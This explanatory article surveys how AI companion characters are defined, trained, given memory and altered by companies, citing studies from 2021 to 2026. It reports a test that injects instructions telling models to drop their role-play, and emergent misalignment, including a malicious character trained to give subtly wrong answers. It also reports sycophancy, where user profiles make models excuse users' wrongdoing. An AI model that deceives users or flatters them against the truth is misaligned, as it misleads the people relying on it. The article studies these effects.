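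The remaining two lines set limits. The first is there because models sometimes write the user's part of a story as well as their own, which MiniMax counts as an error in its tests. The second covers the question that XiaoIce avoided answering. A definition can't guarantee that the model will stay within these limits, so a company that needs a guarantee also needs a filter or some other check outside the model.

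### Giving Beethoven a past

Shao and colleagues wanted characters that depended less on a description. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model released by Meta, for each of nine characters, including Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort.

The training material was a set of scenes reconstructing a character's life. GPT-3.5 read the character's Wikipedia article piece by piece, listed scenes that were likely to have happened in each period, and wrote each one as a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. In one scene, Beethoven's father gives him a harsh music lesson. On average a character had about 1,600 scenes and 750,000 words, and training took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

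To keep characters from showing knowledge they should not have, Shao and colleagues added fewer than 100 "protective" training scenes per character, in which somebody keeps asking about things from outside the character's world and the character is confused. The Beethoven trained without these scenes answered the question about Python, while the one trained with them asked what the words meant. The effect carried over to questions that were not in the training scenes. However, the model has learned to act ignorant, and a persistent user might still get the knowledge out.

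GPT-3.5 then graded interviews with the characters. The characters did better than two prompted models of the same size on personality, memory, stability and not showing knowledge they could not have had, and about as well as the much larger ChatGPT. They were weaker at expressing their values, possibly because their answers were short. GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes, which may have raised the characters' scores.

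When asked about Beethoven's parents, the model trained to play him described a father who beat him for mistakes, a livelier answer than the other models gave. It also described his mother working as a seamstress during his early years in Vienna, but she had died in Bonn five years before he settled there. The error could have come from a generated scene or from the model itself, and the author would have to search 750,000 words to find out. If the character were set out in a written definition, the author could correct the error by changing one line.

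### Open Character Training, step by step

The large AI companies train a personality into their assistants too, but they have published few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a complete method with its code. They used three small models and trained each of them to have 11 different personalities, among them a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one. The training has three steps:

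1. **Constitution.** A person writes about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers many prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Training then makes the in-character answers more likely and the small model's own answers less likely.
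3. **Introspection.** The small model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on all of these.

A model can learn about its character from its own writing, and Maiya and colleagues suspect this is because the texts supply details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a nonchalant version of the model Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model discussed at length how paint dries.

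The training mostly changed the models' manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied only that it could not help. The trained versions also refused, but the sarcastic one added that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

To test how firmly the traits held, Maiya and colleagues added instructions to 500 prompts telling the models to forget any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier predicted which of the 11 personalities each answer came from. Models given a character only through the system prompt often reverted to the default assistant. Steering, which changes a model's activations during use, held up well on two of the three models and badly on the other. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

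In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". A companion can easily face this situation, because a single reply in the wrong voice stays in the context window and makes similar replies more likely. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often a judging model found the fully trained character more coherent than the alternative.

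| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back in character, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Back in character, with introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a prompted character | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than a steered character | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The coherence figures may be somewhat too high, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also used to train the characters' way of talking.

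Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm general ability, except in the malicious character, which had learned to give subtly wrong answers. But in their results, Qwen also did worse with two kind personalities on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving personality, and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. The other two models' scores changed by no more than three points with these personalities. A kind character can evidently become less accurate, so developers should test each model for this.

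### Rewarding a character for staying the same

Neither of these methods directly rewards a character for staying the same person throughout a conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding this consistency in models simulating three kinds of people: a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning and a patient with a mental health problem. The simulated patients tended to recover too fast. A severely depressed one could be thriving after a few turns with the therapist, in part because developers train models to be cheerful and helpful.

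They measured consistency in three ways. In each, a judging model J compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. P is the character definition, and r₁ to r_T are the character's replies.

- **Prompt-to-line:** (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ). This is the share of replies that fit the definition.
- **Line-to-line:** (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and i smaller than t. This is the share of later replies that contradict none of the earlier ones.
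- **Question and answer:** (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ). The judge answers K questions about the character from the definition (aₖ), and again from the conversation up to each turn (âₜₖ). The score is the share of answers that match.

If Bram claimed from his first message to be a retired baker and kept saying so, he would score 1 on line-to-line consistency and 0 on prompt-to-line consistency. Llama 8B showed a smaller gap of the same kind in open-ended chats, scoring 0.99 on line-to-line and 0.62 on prompt-to-line. It almost never contradicted itself but often contradicted its definition, which users who see only the conversation would have trouble noticing.

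Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line score as the reward. The model writes a reply based on the whole conversation so far, the judge scores it against the definition, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring replies more likely. Consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, compared with the untrained model. It stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns. Training on examples of good replies helped less.

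The judge is reasonably trustworthy. It agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of the prompt-to-line decisions, depending on the task, while the raters agreed with one another only 70% to 75% of the time.

The reward's main weakness is that it counts every departure from the definition as a mistake. A patient who improves because the therapy is good loses as many points as one who has forgotten his illness, and Bram would lose points for softening towards Jonas. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified change. A designer could perhaps avoid this by updating the definition as the character develops, so that the judge compares replies with the current version.

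### One model for a million characters

MiniMax, which runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, trains one model to play whatever character a definition describes, because a service with a huge number of characters can hardly train a model for each. The model, M2-her, came out on 23 January 2026, according to the model listing *MiniMax M2-her*.

To train M2-her, MiniMax first has models play both sides of a conversation, using descriptions from a library of more than a million characters and users. A planning program guides the plot and mood. A judging model periodically reviews the latest stretch and rewrites whatever has gone wrong, and the conversation continues from the corrected text. M2-her then learns from real users' behavior, such as how long they stay and when they press the button for a new reply. MiniMax found that session length predicts satisfaction better than the number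 of turns, which was XiaoIce's target. Training on either measure risks making a character clingy.

Training a model to please the average user can also make its characters more alike. MiniMax noticed that even obscure characters have loyal users, who like them for their oddities, and that this training would remove those oddities. It therefore stops this stage of training as soon as the replies become less varied, often by the second pass through the data.

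MiniMax gave up on defining the ideal reply, because a prickly character who is asked "Do you like me?" could answer in several good ways. Errors are easier to agree on, such as mixing up who is who or breaking the rules of the story's world. On MiniMax's own benchmark, which tests for such errors in conversations of 100 turns, M2-her came first overall and fifth on storytelling.

### Text or weights

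A written definition is cheap to use. M2-her cost $0.30 per million input tokens in April 2026, so sending a 1,000-token definition with each of 10,000 replies would cost $3, or $0.30 if the provider stores the repeated text. Training a small model for an hour is not very expensive either. Storing separate weights for each character is a larger burden, which Maiya and colleagues reduced by training adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged.

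Text is also much faster to change, but training gave firmer characters in the experiments above, at least on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models may keep to a written character better, but Maiya and colleagues did not test any. Firmness is a drawback when a trait turns out to be bad. It is sensible to train the broad temperament and leave names, facts and anything experimental to the text.

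The side effects of training are harder to foresee, because a trait learned in one kind of conversation can appear in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside the area of training. They found a roughly straight line:

probit(rate outside) ≈ a + b × probit(rate inside)

The probit is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Models of different sizes, from both the Qwen and Llama families, fell on much the same line. Shorter or gentler training mostly moved a model down the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training different layers of the network could change the slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers reduced the spread and kept most of the intended learning.

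Models trained on narrow, flawed data, such as insecure computer code, can start behaving badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that such training also harms a model's ability to keep different characters apart. In a service that runs many characters on one model, this would affect all of them.

Training unrelated to personality can change how well a model follows a definition. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, makes a model's performance depend less on the character it is playing. This training also makes the model less expressive in the role, and the paper proposes a modified method to restore the expressiveness. According to *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), further training can make a model respond more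 strongly to character prompts overall but more weakly to a particular attribute. An author who moves Bram to a newer model should therefore expect to adjust Bram's definition.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts written to give a model a personality also change its results on tests of ability and safety.

### What it means to have a trait

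Researchers often check a character's personality with a questionnaire made for people. Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether such questionnaires work for language models. They gave 18 models two personality tests, one with 300 statements and one with 44, in 1,250 variations of the prompt. The two tests should agree if they measure something real. They did not agree for models without fine-tuning, such as Llama 2 70B, where the average correlation was 0.00. The average was 0.82 for the fine-tuned chat version of that model and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

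Serapio-García and colleagues then had four models write social media posts under the same prompts that had set their traits. A separate program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people. The researchers conclude that the questionnaires measure a personality that also appears in the models' behavior.

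However, the comparison with people favors the models. A prompt describing the model as extremely anxious came before both the questionnaire and the posts, and the posts were full of words like "stressed" and "nervous". People get no such instruction before they write, and few are as extreme as the personalities in the prompts. The high correlation shows that models apply a description consistently in their writing, which is useful for a companion, but such a prompt is already very close to an instruction to write in that mood.

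In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 12 fine-tuned models on behaviour further removed from the instruction. The tasks included a card game that rewards and punishes risk, a test of social bias, questions that required the model to state its confidence, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

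Giving models a character description did not close the gap between how they rated themselves and how they behaved. Models given an agreeable character rated themselves as far more agreeable, but were generally no more likely to give in to the user over a dilemma. A description that stressed self-control changed the models' answers about self-control but had no clear effect on their risk-taking.

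Some of this depends on what one expects of a trait. An agreeable person can be kind and still refuse to change their mind about a moral question, so a model that does the same may still be agreeable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, also cites doubts about whether human traits apply to language models at all. Model size may also matter, since in the largest Qwen model 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in humans, the only result clearly above chance. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and are now common.

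The two studies are compatible if a description mainly affects behaviour that resembles it. Calling Bram "gruff" changes how he talks, because the word describes a way of talking, but it is a poor guide to how he plays cards. This also limits what the study of life events described earlier can show, because it relied on a questionnaire. Its characters described themselves differently after a divorce, but they may not have acted any differently.

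Maiya and colleagues tested the model's choices instead of giving it a questionnaire. They offered it two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judging model infer the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, they calculated a chess-style rating for each trait. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so three quite different models had come to prefer similar traits. This is better evidence than a self-description, but it still concerns manner in ordinary chats. If Bram must stand firm when Jonas wants to drive home drunk, his author should write that into the definition and test that conversation.

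## Memory that shapes a character, 2021 to 2026

Developers added memory so that chatbots would remember the people they talked to. But stored memories can change how a character behaves as well as the information available to it.

Early chatbots could take in little of a past conversation. The first BlenderBot could read only 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) tried to extend this limited memory. They collected a data set called Multi-Session Chat, in which paid workers played the Persona-Chat characters over as many as five sessions, with an imaginary gap of hours or days before each new one. Between sessions, other workers wrote down the points worth remembering about each speaker. The researchers then trained a model to write such notes itself and look them up later.

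In a fifth session, people rated one version with notes 3.65 out of 5 for engagingness, compared with 3.14 for BlenderBot. It referred to the other person's earlier topics in 33.8% of its replies, compared with 14.5% for BlenderBot, but mentioned its own about as often as BlenderBot did. The paper describes the notes as extensions of the original profiles. A character that started with five sentences would soon have many more that its author didn't write.

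### Twenty-five characters in a small town

For *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, whose 25 characters get up, go to work, gossip and throw parties. The characters ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

Each character begins as one paragraph about a job, a family and some neighbours. The harness splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as a memory. Everything the character later does or sees goes into the same list, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. The fact that the pharmacist John Lin loves his family is one entry among many, as is an observation that the refrigerator is empty. Each entry is a sentence stored with the times the harness created it and last retrieved it. Park and colleagues expected the characters to change as new entries were added to the original ones.

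The list soon becomes too long for the context window, so the harness has to choose. It gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.37 after 200 hours.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory is created. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
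- **Relevance** is the similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the current situation.

The harness rescales each of these so that the lowest value in the memory stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them up for each memory and copies the top-scoring memories into the prompt until the space runs out.

### Why the quarrel beats the wedding

Suppose Bram, the retired ferry captain, used this formula and had only three memories. Jonas asks him about the wedding of Jonas's sister. The invented figures in brackets give the hours since each memory's last retrieval, its importance and its similarity to the question.

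| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas describes the wedding (200, 8, 0.82) | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Jonas remarks on the rain (1, 2, 0.30) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Jonas and Bram quarrel (50, 9, 0.45) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.94 |

The memory of the quarrel ranks higher, although the question was about the wedding. If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will include the quarrel, and Bram will have to answer without any record of the wedding. If both fit, he can answer the question, but the quarrel may still affect his tone.

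The result is also rather fragile, because rescaling makes each score depend on the rest of the list. If the list gains a fourth memory that is 400 hours old and as trivial and irrelevant as the rain, the wedding is no longer the oldest memory. Its score rises to 2.13, which puts it ahead of the quarrel at 2.04. A designer who wants Bram to stick to the subject can give relevance more weight. In the original three-memory example, doubling that weight puts the wedding ahead by 2.86 to 2.23.

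Retrieving a memory also renews its recency. If the harness retrieves only the quarrel and Jonas repeats his question an hour later, the quarrel scores 2.29 and the wedding still scores 1.86. This could reinforce a mood. If Bram recalls the quarrel and answers curtly, the curt exchange becomes a new memory, and both are then easy to retrieve. This is an inference from the formula that Park and colleagues did not test.

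### Reflection and planning

Stored events alone led to shallow choices. When a user asked a student called Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour. The two only ever passed each other, but they did so often that Wolfgang appeared in many of Klaus's memories.

Park and colleagues addressed this with reflection. The harness adds up the importance scores of recent events, and when the total passes 150, it shows the model the character's latest 100 memories. The model proposes three questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The harness retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws five conclusions, citing the entries that support each one. The harness adds the conclusions to the memory stream as new memories. Characters in Smallville reflected two or three times a day. With reflection, Klaus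 chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

A reflection can draw on earlier reflections, so a character's view of itself can be several steps removed from anything that happened. Someone who finds a false conclusion can use the citations to trace it back to its source. Reflection in Smallville only adds memories, whereas in some later simulations, such as *MicroVerse*, it can rewrite a character's stated identity. Even so, Smallville's harness regularly writes a new summary of each character's goals and disposition, and new memories can influence that summary.

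Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was plausible each time. The harness therefore prompts the model to outline the day in five to eight parts, then break these down into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plans also go into the memory stream. As the day goes on, the model checks whether anything the character has just seen is a reason to change the plan. For example, when John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, he stops to ask about the music Eddy is composing.

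### How believable the characters were

To test this, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time. For example, they asked each character to introduce itself and to say what it would do if its breakfast were burning. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank players.

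| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid workers writing as the character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings mean that people would prefer the full system to the version without any of the three about 93% of the time, and to the version without reflection about 69% of the time. Memory therefore made the largest difference, and reflection made a smaller improvement. The reduced versions answered after two days run by the full system, so the gaps might have been wider if each version had run those days itself. Beating the paid workers is a modest achievement, because they were not professional writers and Park and colleagues had to replace four of their 25 sets of answers.

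The characters seldom invented memories, but they embellished them. Isabella, who works at the town's café, knew that her neighbour Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, because the model's training data included the economist of the same name. Characters also gave odd answers when they retrieved only some of the relevant memories. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party, but was not sure there was a party.

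Park and colleagues also warn that a carefully worded conversation might convince a character that something happened when it did not. A companion would face this risk every day, since most of what it stores about its user is what the user has said.

### What happened to Isabella's interests

The characters in Smallville were too polite. Mei often greeted her husband John formally, asked about his day and ended with "It was good talking to you as always." The characters were also too cooperative. Other residents suggested ideas for Isabella's party that did not suit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, but she rarely said no. Over time her interests moved towards those of other people, and when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

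Park and colleagues suspect that the politeness came from fine-tuning the model to be helpful. The memory stream may have made the effect last. Whenever Isabella agreed to something, the harness stored the conversation and could retrieve it when the subject came up again. These records showed her being keen on the idea, so a human reader might also conclude from them that she loved Shakespeare.

This is a single observation from a two-day simulation. Nobody removed the conversations to see whether Isabella's old interests came back, so it is uncertain how much of the change memory caused. But it is a clear case of drift, and no single step looks like a mistake. A designer could try to prevent it by keeping the original description out of the memory stream and sending it with every prompt, as most companion apps do, or by storing each idea with the name of whoever suggested it.

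### Forgetting on a curve

Nothing ever left the memory stream in Smallville. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, wanted a companion that could forget, because they thought this would make it seem more natural. They adapted the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is the share of the memory that remains, t is the time since the companion last recalled it, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1, and each recall raises it by 1 and resets t to 0.

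*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* uses this rule, counts t in days and deletes a memory once R falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a memory the companion never recalls lasts three days. A memory it has recalled four times lasts fifteen days after the latest recall, because e^(−3/1) and e^(−15/5) both equal about 0.05.

The formula's weakness is that it counts only how often a memory comes up. If Jonas mentions his nut allergy once and makes the same joke about seagulls every morning, Bram will forget the allergy and remember the joke. An importance score like the one in Smallville would help. Zhong and colleagues describe their rule as exploratory and highly simplified.

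There is little evidence that forgetting improves a companion. Zhong and colleagues built a companion called SiliconFriend, had ChatGPT play 15 users over ten days, and wrote 194 questions about what those users had said and heard, but did not compare results with and without forgetting. In their published example, a user asks on 10 May about advice from 3 May, and all three versions of SiliconFriend answer correctly. If t counted days and nobody had mentioned the advice in between, R would have been below 0.001, so forgetting was presumably switched off or much slower. The embedded system's tests did not simulate the passage of time.

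The same experiment shows that finding a memory is easier than using it. On the English questions, the version running on BELLE, a small open model, retrieved the right memory 81.4% of the time but scored only 0.479 out of 1 for correct answers. The ChatGPT version retrieved the right memory less often, 76.3% of the time, but scored 0.716.

### Memory that the model edits

MemoryBank uses fixed rules to select what to keep. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of this to the model. Its design copies the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk.

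The context window has three parts. The first holds system instructions, which the model cannot change. The second is a fixed-size block for important facts about the user and the character the model is playing. The model can rewrite this block by calling functions that the harness provides. The remaining space holds recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the top.

When the window is about 70% full, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the harness removes a large batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and combines them with the old summary to make a new one. The original messages stay in a database that the model can search.

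Packer and colleagues tested this on Multi-Session Chat with questions about details from earlier sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly by itself and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before it can manage its own memory. The plain models were at a disadvantage because they saw only a summary of the past sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text, so the results also show how much detail a summary loses.

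Packer and colleagues' consistency test measures memory for facts. They did not check whether a character kept its personality while it could edit its own block. The model can use the same functions to correct a fact about Jonas or change one about Bram. To guard against this, a designer could put Bram's definition in the read-only part and keep only the facts about Jonas in the block.

Many later systems also let a model manage stored facts, and *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes several of them. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from a conversation and, for each one, adds it, changes or deletes an existing entry, or does nothing. This keeps the store tidy, but a wrong deletion is hard to notice unless the harness keeps the old version.

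### Refreshing the summary every ten turns

A more recent approach lets a character's description change but tries to control how. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for digital twins, characters that imitate a particular user. Each twin has a "memory anchor", a summary of its identity, speaking style, values, limits and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a separate step rewrites the anchor using the old anchor, the recent dialogue and the twin's intended personality traits. The model then answers using the new anchor and the last part of the conversation.

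After ten turns, the anchor might record that Bram has promised to teach Jonas knots, while the trait list would still describe him as gruff. If Bram has just been unusually sweet, the writer has to decide whether this is a new side of him or a lapse. The trait list is important here because a wrong decision would go into the anchor and affect the next ten turns.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight fictional characters in conversations of 100 turns. A judging model rated the characters with a refreshed anchor 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.61 for characters with a fixed prompt. Speaking style improved most, from 3.47 to 4.38.

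It is unclear how much of this came from the refreshing, because the characters with a fixed prompt also had the whole conversation in their context window, while the others had only the recent part. A long history can itself make a character drift from its definition, so dropping it may have helped even without a new summary. The paper reports no test of the original prompt with a short history, which would have settled the question.

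In another experiment, seven characters played Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluff, for 100 turns. The table shows how far, on average, their Big Five traits ended up from their targets. Lin and colleagues score each trait from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fixed prompt | Refreshed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.013 | 0.015 |

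Refreshing reduced drift on three of the four models, but not on the one that drifted least to begin with. Even the largest deviation is less than 4% of the scale, and a user would probably not notice the difference. These are also older models.

The system has an elaborate memory behind the anchor. It keeps up to 20 recent turns unchanged, summarises older ones as events, and draws general conclusions from the summaries. Each summary links back to the original dialogue, and the system regularly compares the two and repairs errors, which is a sensible way to address the distortion that repeated summarising causes. The separate layers seem to matter less than having a memory at all. On 300 questions about long conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.628 with the whole system, 0.625 without the general conclusions, 0.630 without the event summaries, and 0.417 without any memory.

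### What a character should not know

A good memory can also make a model break character by supplying facts the character could not know. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes works out a messenger's past while Inspector Lestrade is elsewhere. A model playing Lestrade should not be able to confirm the deduction, but if the harness searches the whole novel for relevant passages, it will find that scene and give it to the model.

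*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels every fact with the characters who may know it. A character may know a fact because they took part in the event, they saw it, their organisation shares it, or everyone in that world knows it. A language model proposes the labels, and the researchers check them against the book. The result is 12,468 labelled facts covering eight novels and 50 characters.

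When a user asks Lestrade something, the harness first finds scenes from his past, written in his voice. The model then writes follow-up questions about what is missing, and the harness searches only the facts that Lestrade may know. If these do not contain the answer, the model has to say in Lestrade's voice that he does not know.

A third part of the memory stores how a character behaves in different situations, such as Lestrade's cautious deference to Holmes, with passages from the book as examples. This is meant to stop a character from sounding the same in every scene.

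The test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer, and in the other 1,944 the right choice is to say that one cannot answer. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either result is low:

score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the number of questions of each type, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares answered correctly. All the systems ran on GPT-5 mini.

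| System | Answers what it may know | Declines what it may not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval from the book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best rival | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| Labelled memory | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| Same facts, labels ignored | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| Same facts, labels shuffled | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6 |

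Ordinary retrieval made the characters better informed but much less believable. They declined only 10% of the forbidden questions, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among the five options. The last two rows are the best evidence that the labels matter, because only the labels differ between them.

The test favours the system in one respect, because the same labels determine both what a character may know and which questions it should decline. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels work, but not how well a system would do if it had to label new events itself. A companion would have to do this, because nobody checks its memories by hand.

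Labels on stored facts also don't affect what the model learned in training. GPT-5 mini's training data probably included text about Sherlock Holmes, and for that kind of knowledge the system relies on an instruction in the prompt. Shao and colleagues addressed the problem in the weights, using protective training scenes that taught a model to act ignorant. Their method could be combined with the labels.

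Tang and colleagues also had a model compare stories written with their system and with other methods. On four of five models, their system won most of the comparisons on every measure. On deepseek-v4pro, however, a plain character profile did better on some measures. In stories without a script, the judging model preferred the memory system for fidelity to the character only 30.4% of the time. A complicated memory may hinder some models, so a simple prompt is worth testing too. The memory system uses only 7.4% more tokens and 11.6% more time per reply than a simpler, single-pass version.

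### User profiles and agreement

Companions also store a description of the user. MemoryBank had the model summarise each user's personality and emotions every day and included the summary in its prompts. ChatGPT and many other assistants now have similar features. The aim is to tailor replies to the user, but this can make a model less likely to tell users they are wrong.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this at MIT and Penn State University. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which readers had judged to be bad behavior. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, and gave them to five models. A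 reply counted as too agreeable if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short profile that a model had written from those conversations. The table shows how often the replies were too agreeable and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

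| Model | No context | Past conversations | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles had a large effect on three of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from being the most critical to excusing the user in roughly three quarters of its replies. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers left out.

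The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have influenced the models more than the facts about the student did. Two other results support this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how agreeable it was. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT report by Zewe, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

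The results for political views were different. The students rated how closely explanations of subjects such as taxes and immigration matched their own opinions. Past conversations alone did not significantly change these ratings. But when a model's picture of a student's politics was very accurate, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

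The study has limits as a guide to designing companions. It used default assistants rather than invented characters, its user profiles may have been simpler than commercial ones, and two weeks is a short time for a companion. Jain and colleagues expect the effect to grow over longer periods. The models are also from 2025, and the newest, GPT 5.1, did not become more agreeable. A user profile therefore doesn't always make a model more agreeable, but a developer cannot assume that a given model will be unaffected.

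For Bram, the risk is that a note such as "Jonas takes criticism badly" slowly overrides the word "gruff" in his definition. Jain and colleagues suggest that systems retrieve only the details relevant to the question, show users which memories influenced a reply, and let them turn personalisation down. They also suggest comparing a reply with one the model gives without any context. An operator can easily test Bram this way by asking him whether Jonas was wrong to miss his mother's birthday, once with Jonas's profile in the prompt and once without it.

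## When companies changed the character, 2023 to 2026

Companies change characters on purpose, usually to stop some harm. They can edit the prompt, filter messages on the way in or out, put a new model behind the same name, restrict who may use the character, or close it down. A character can also drift without any update, as Isabella did when she borrowed a love of Shakespeare, so users who notice a difference often have to guess whether the company caused it.

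### Replika, February 2023

Replika is an app in which each user has one companion to name, dress and talk to. By early 2023 many users were in romantic relationships with theirs, and paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play. In early February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of age checks. Around the same time, companions in all countries began responding to sexual messages by changing the subject.

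Luka seems to have changed the companions mainly through a filter. They kept their names, looks and stored memories, but users described them as cold or "lobotomised", and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide helplines. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February, but not those who joined later, go back to the version of 30 January.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied users' reactions to the update and ran experiments to test what explained them. After the update, users tended to feel that their companion was no longer the same one. The stronger this feeling was, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They also mourned the loss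 of their companion more than the loss of various other products.

Forum posts are a poor guide to how many users felt this way, because upset people post more. The experiments are better evidence that users grieve because the companion seems to have become someone else. A filter can have this effect if it blocks what a user considers central to the relationship, even though the operator may think of the filter as separate from the character. Refusals in the companion's own voice probably make things worse, because they look like personal rejection. A plain notice from the company might hurt less.

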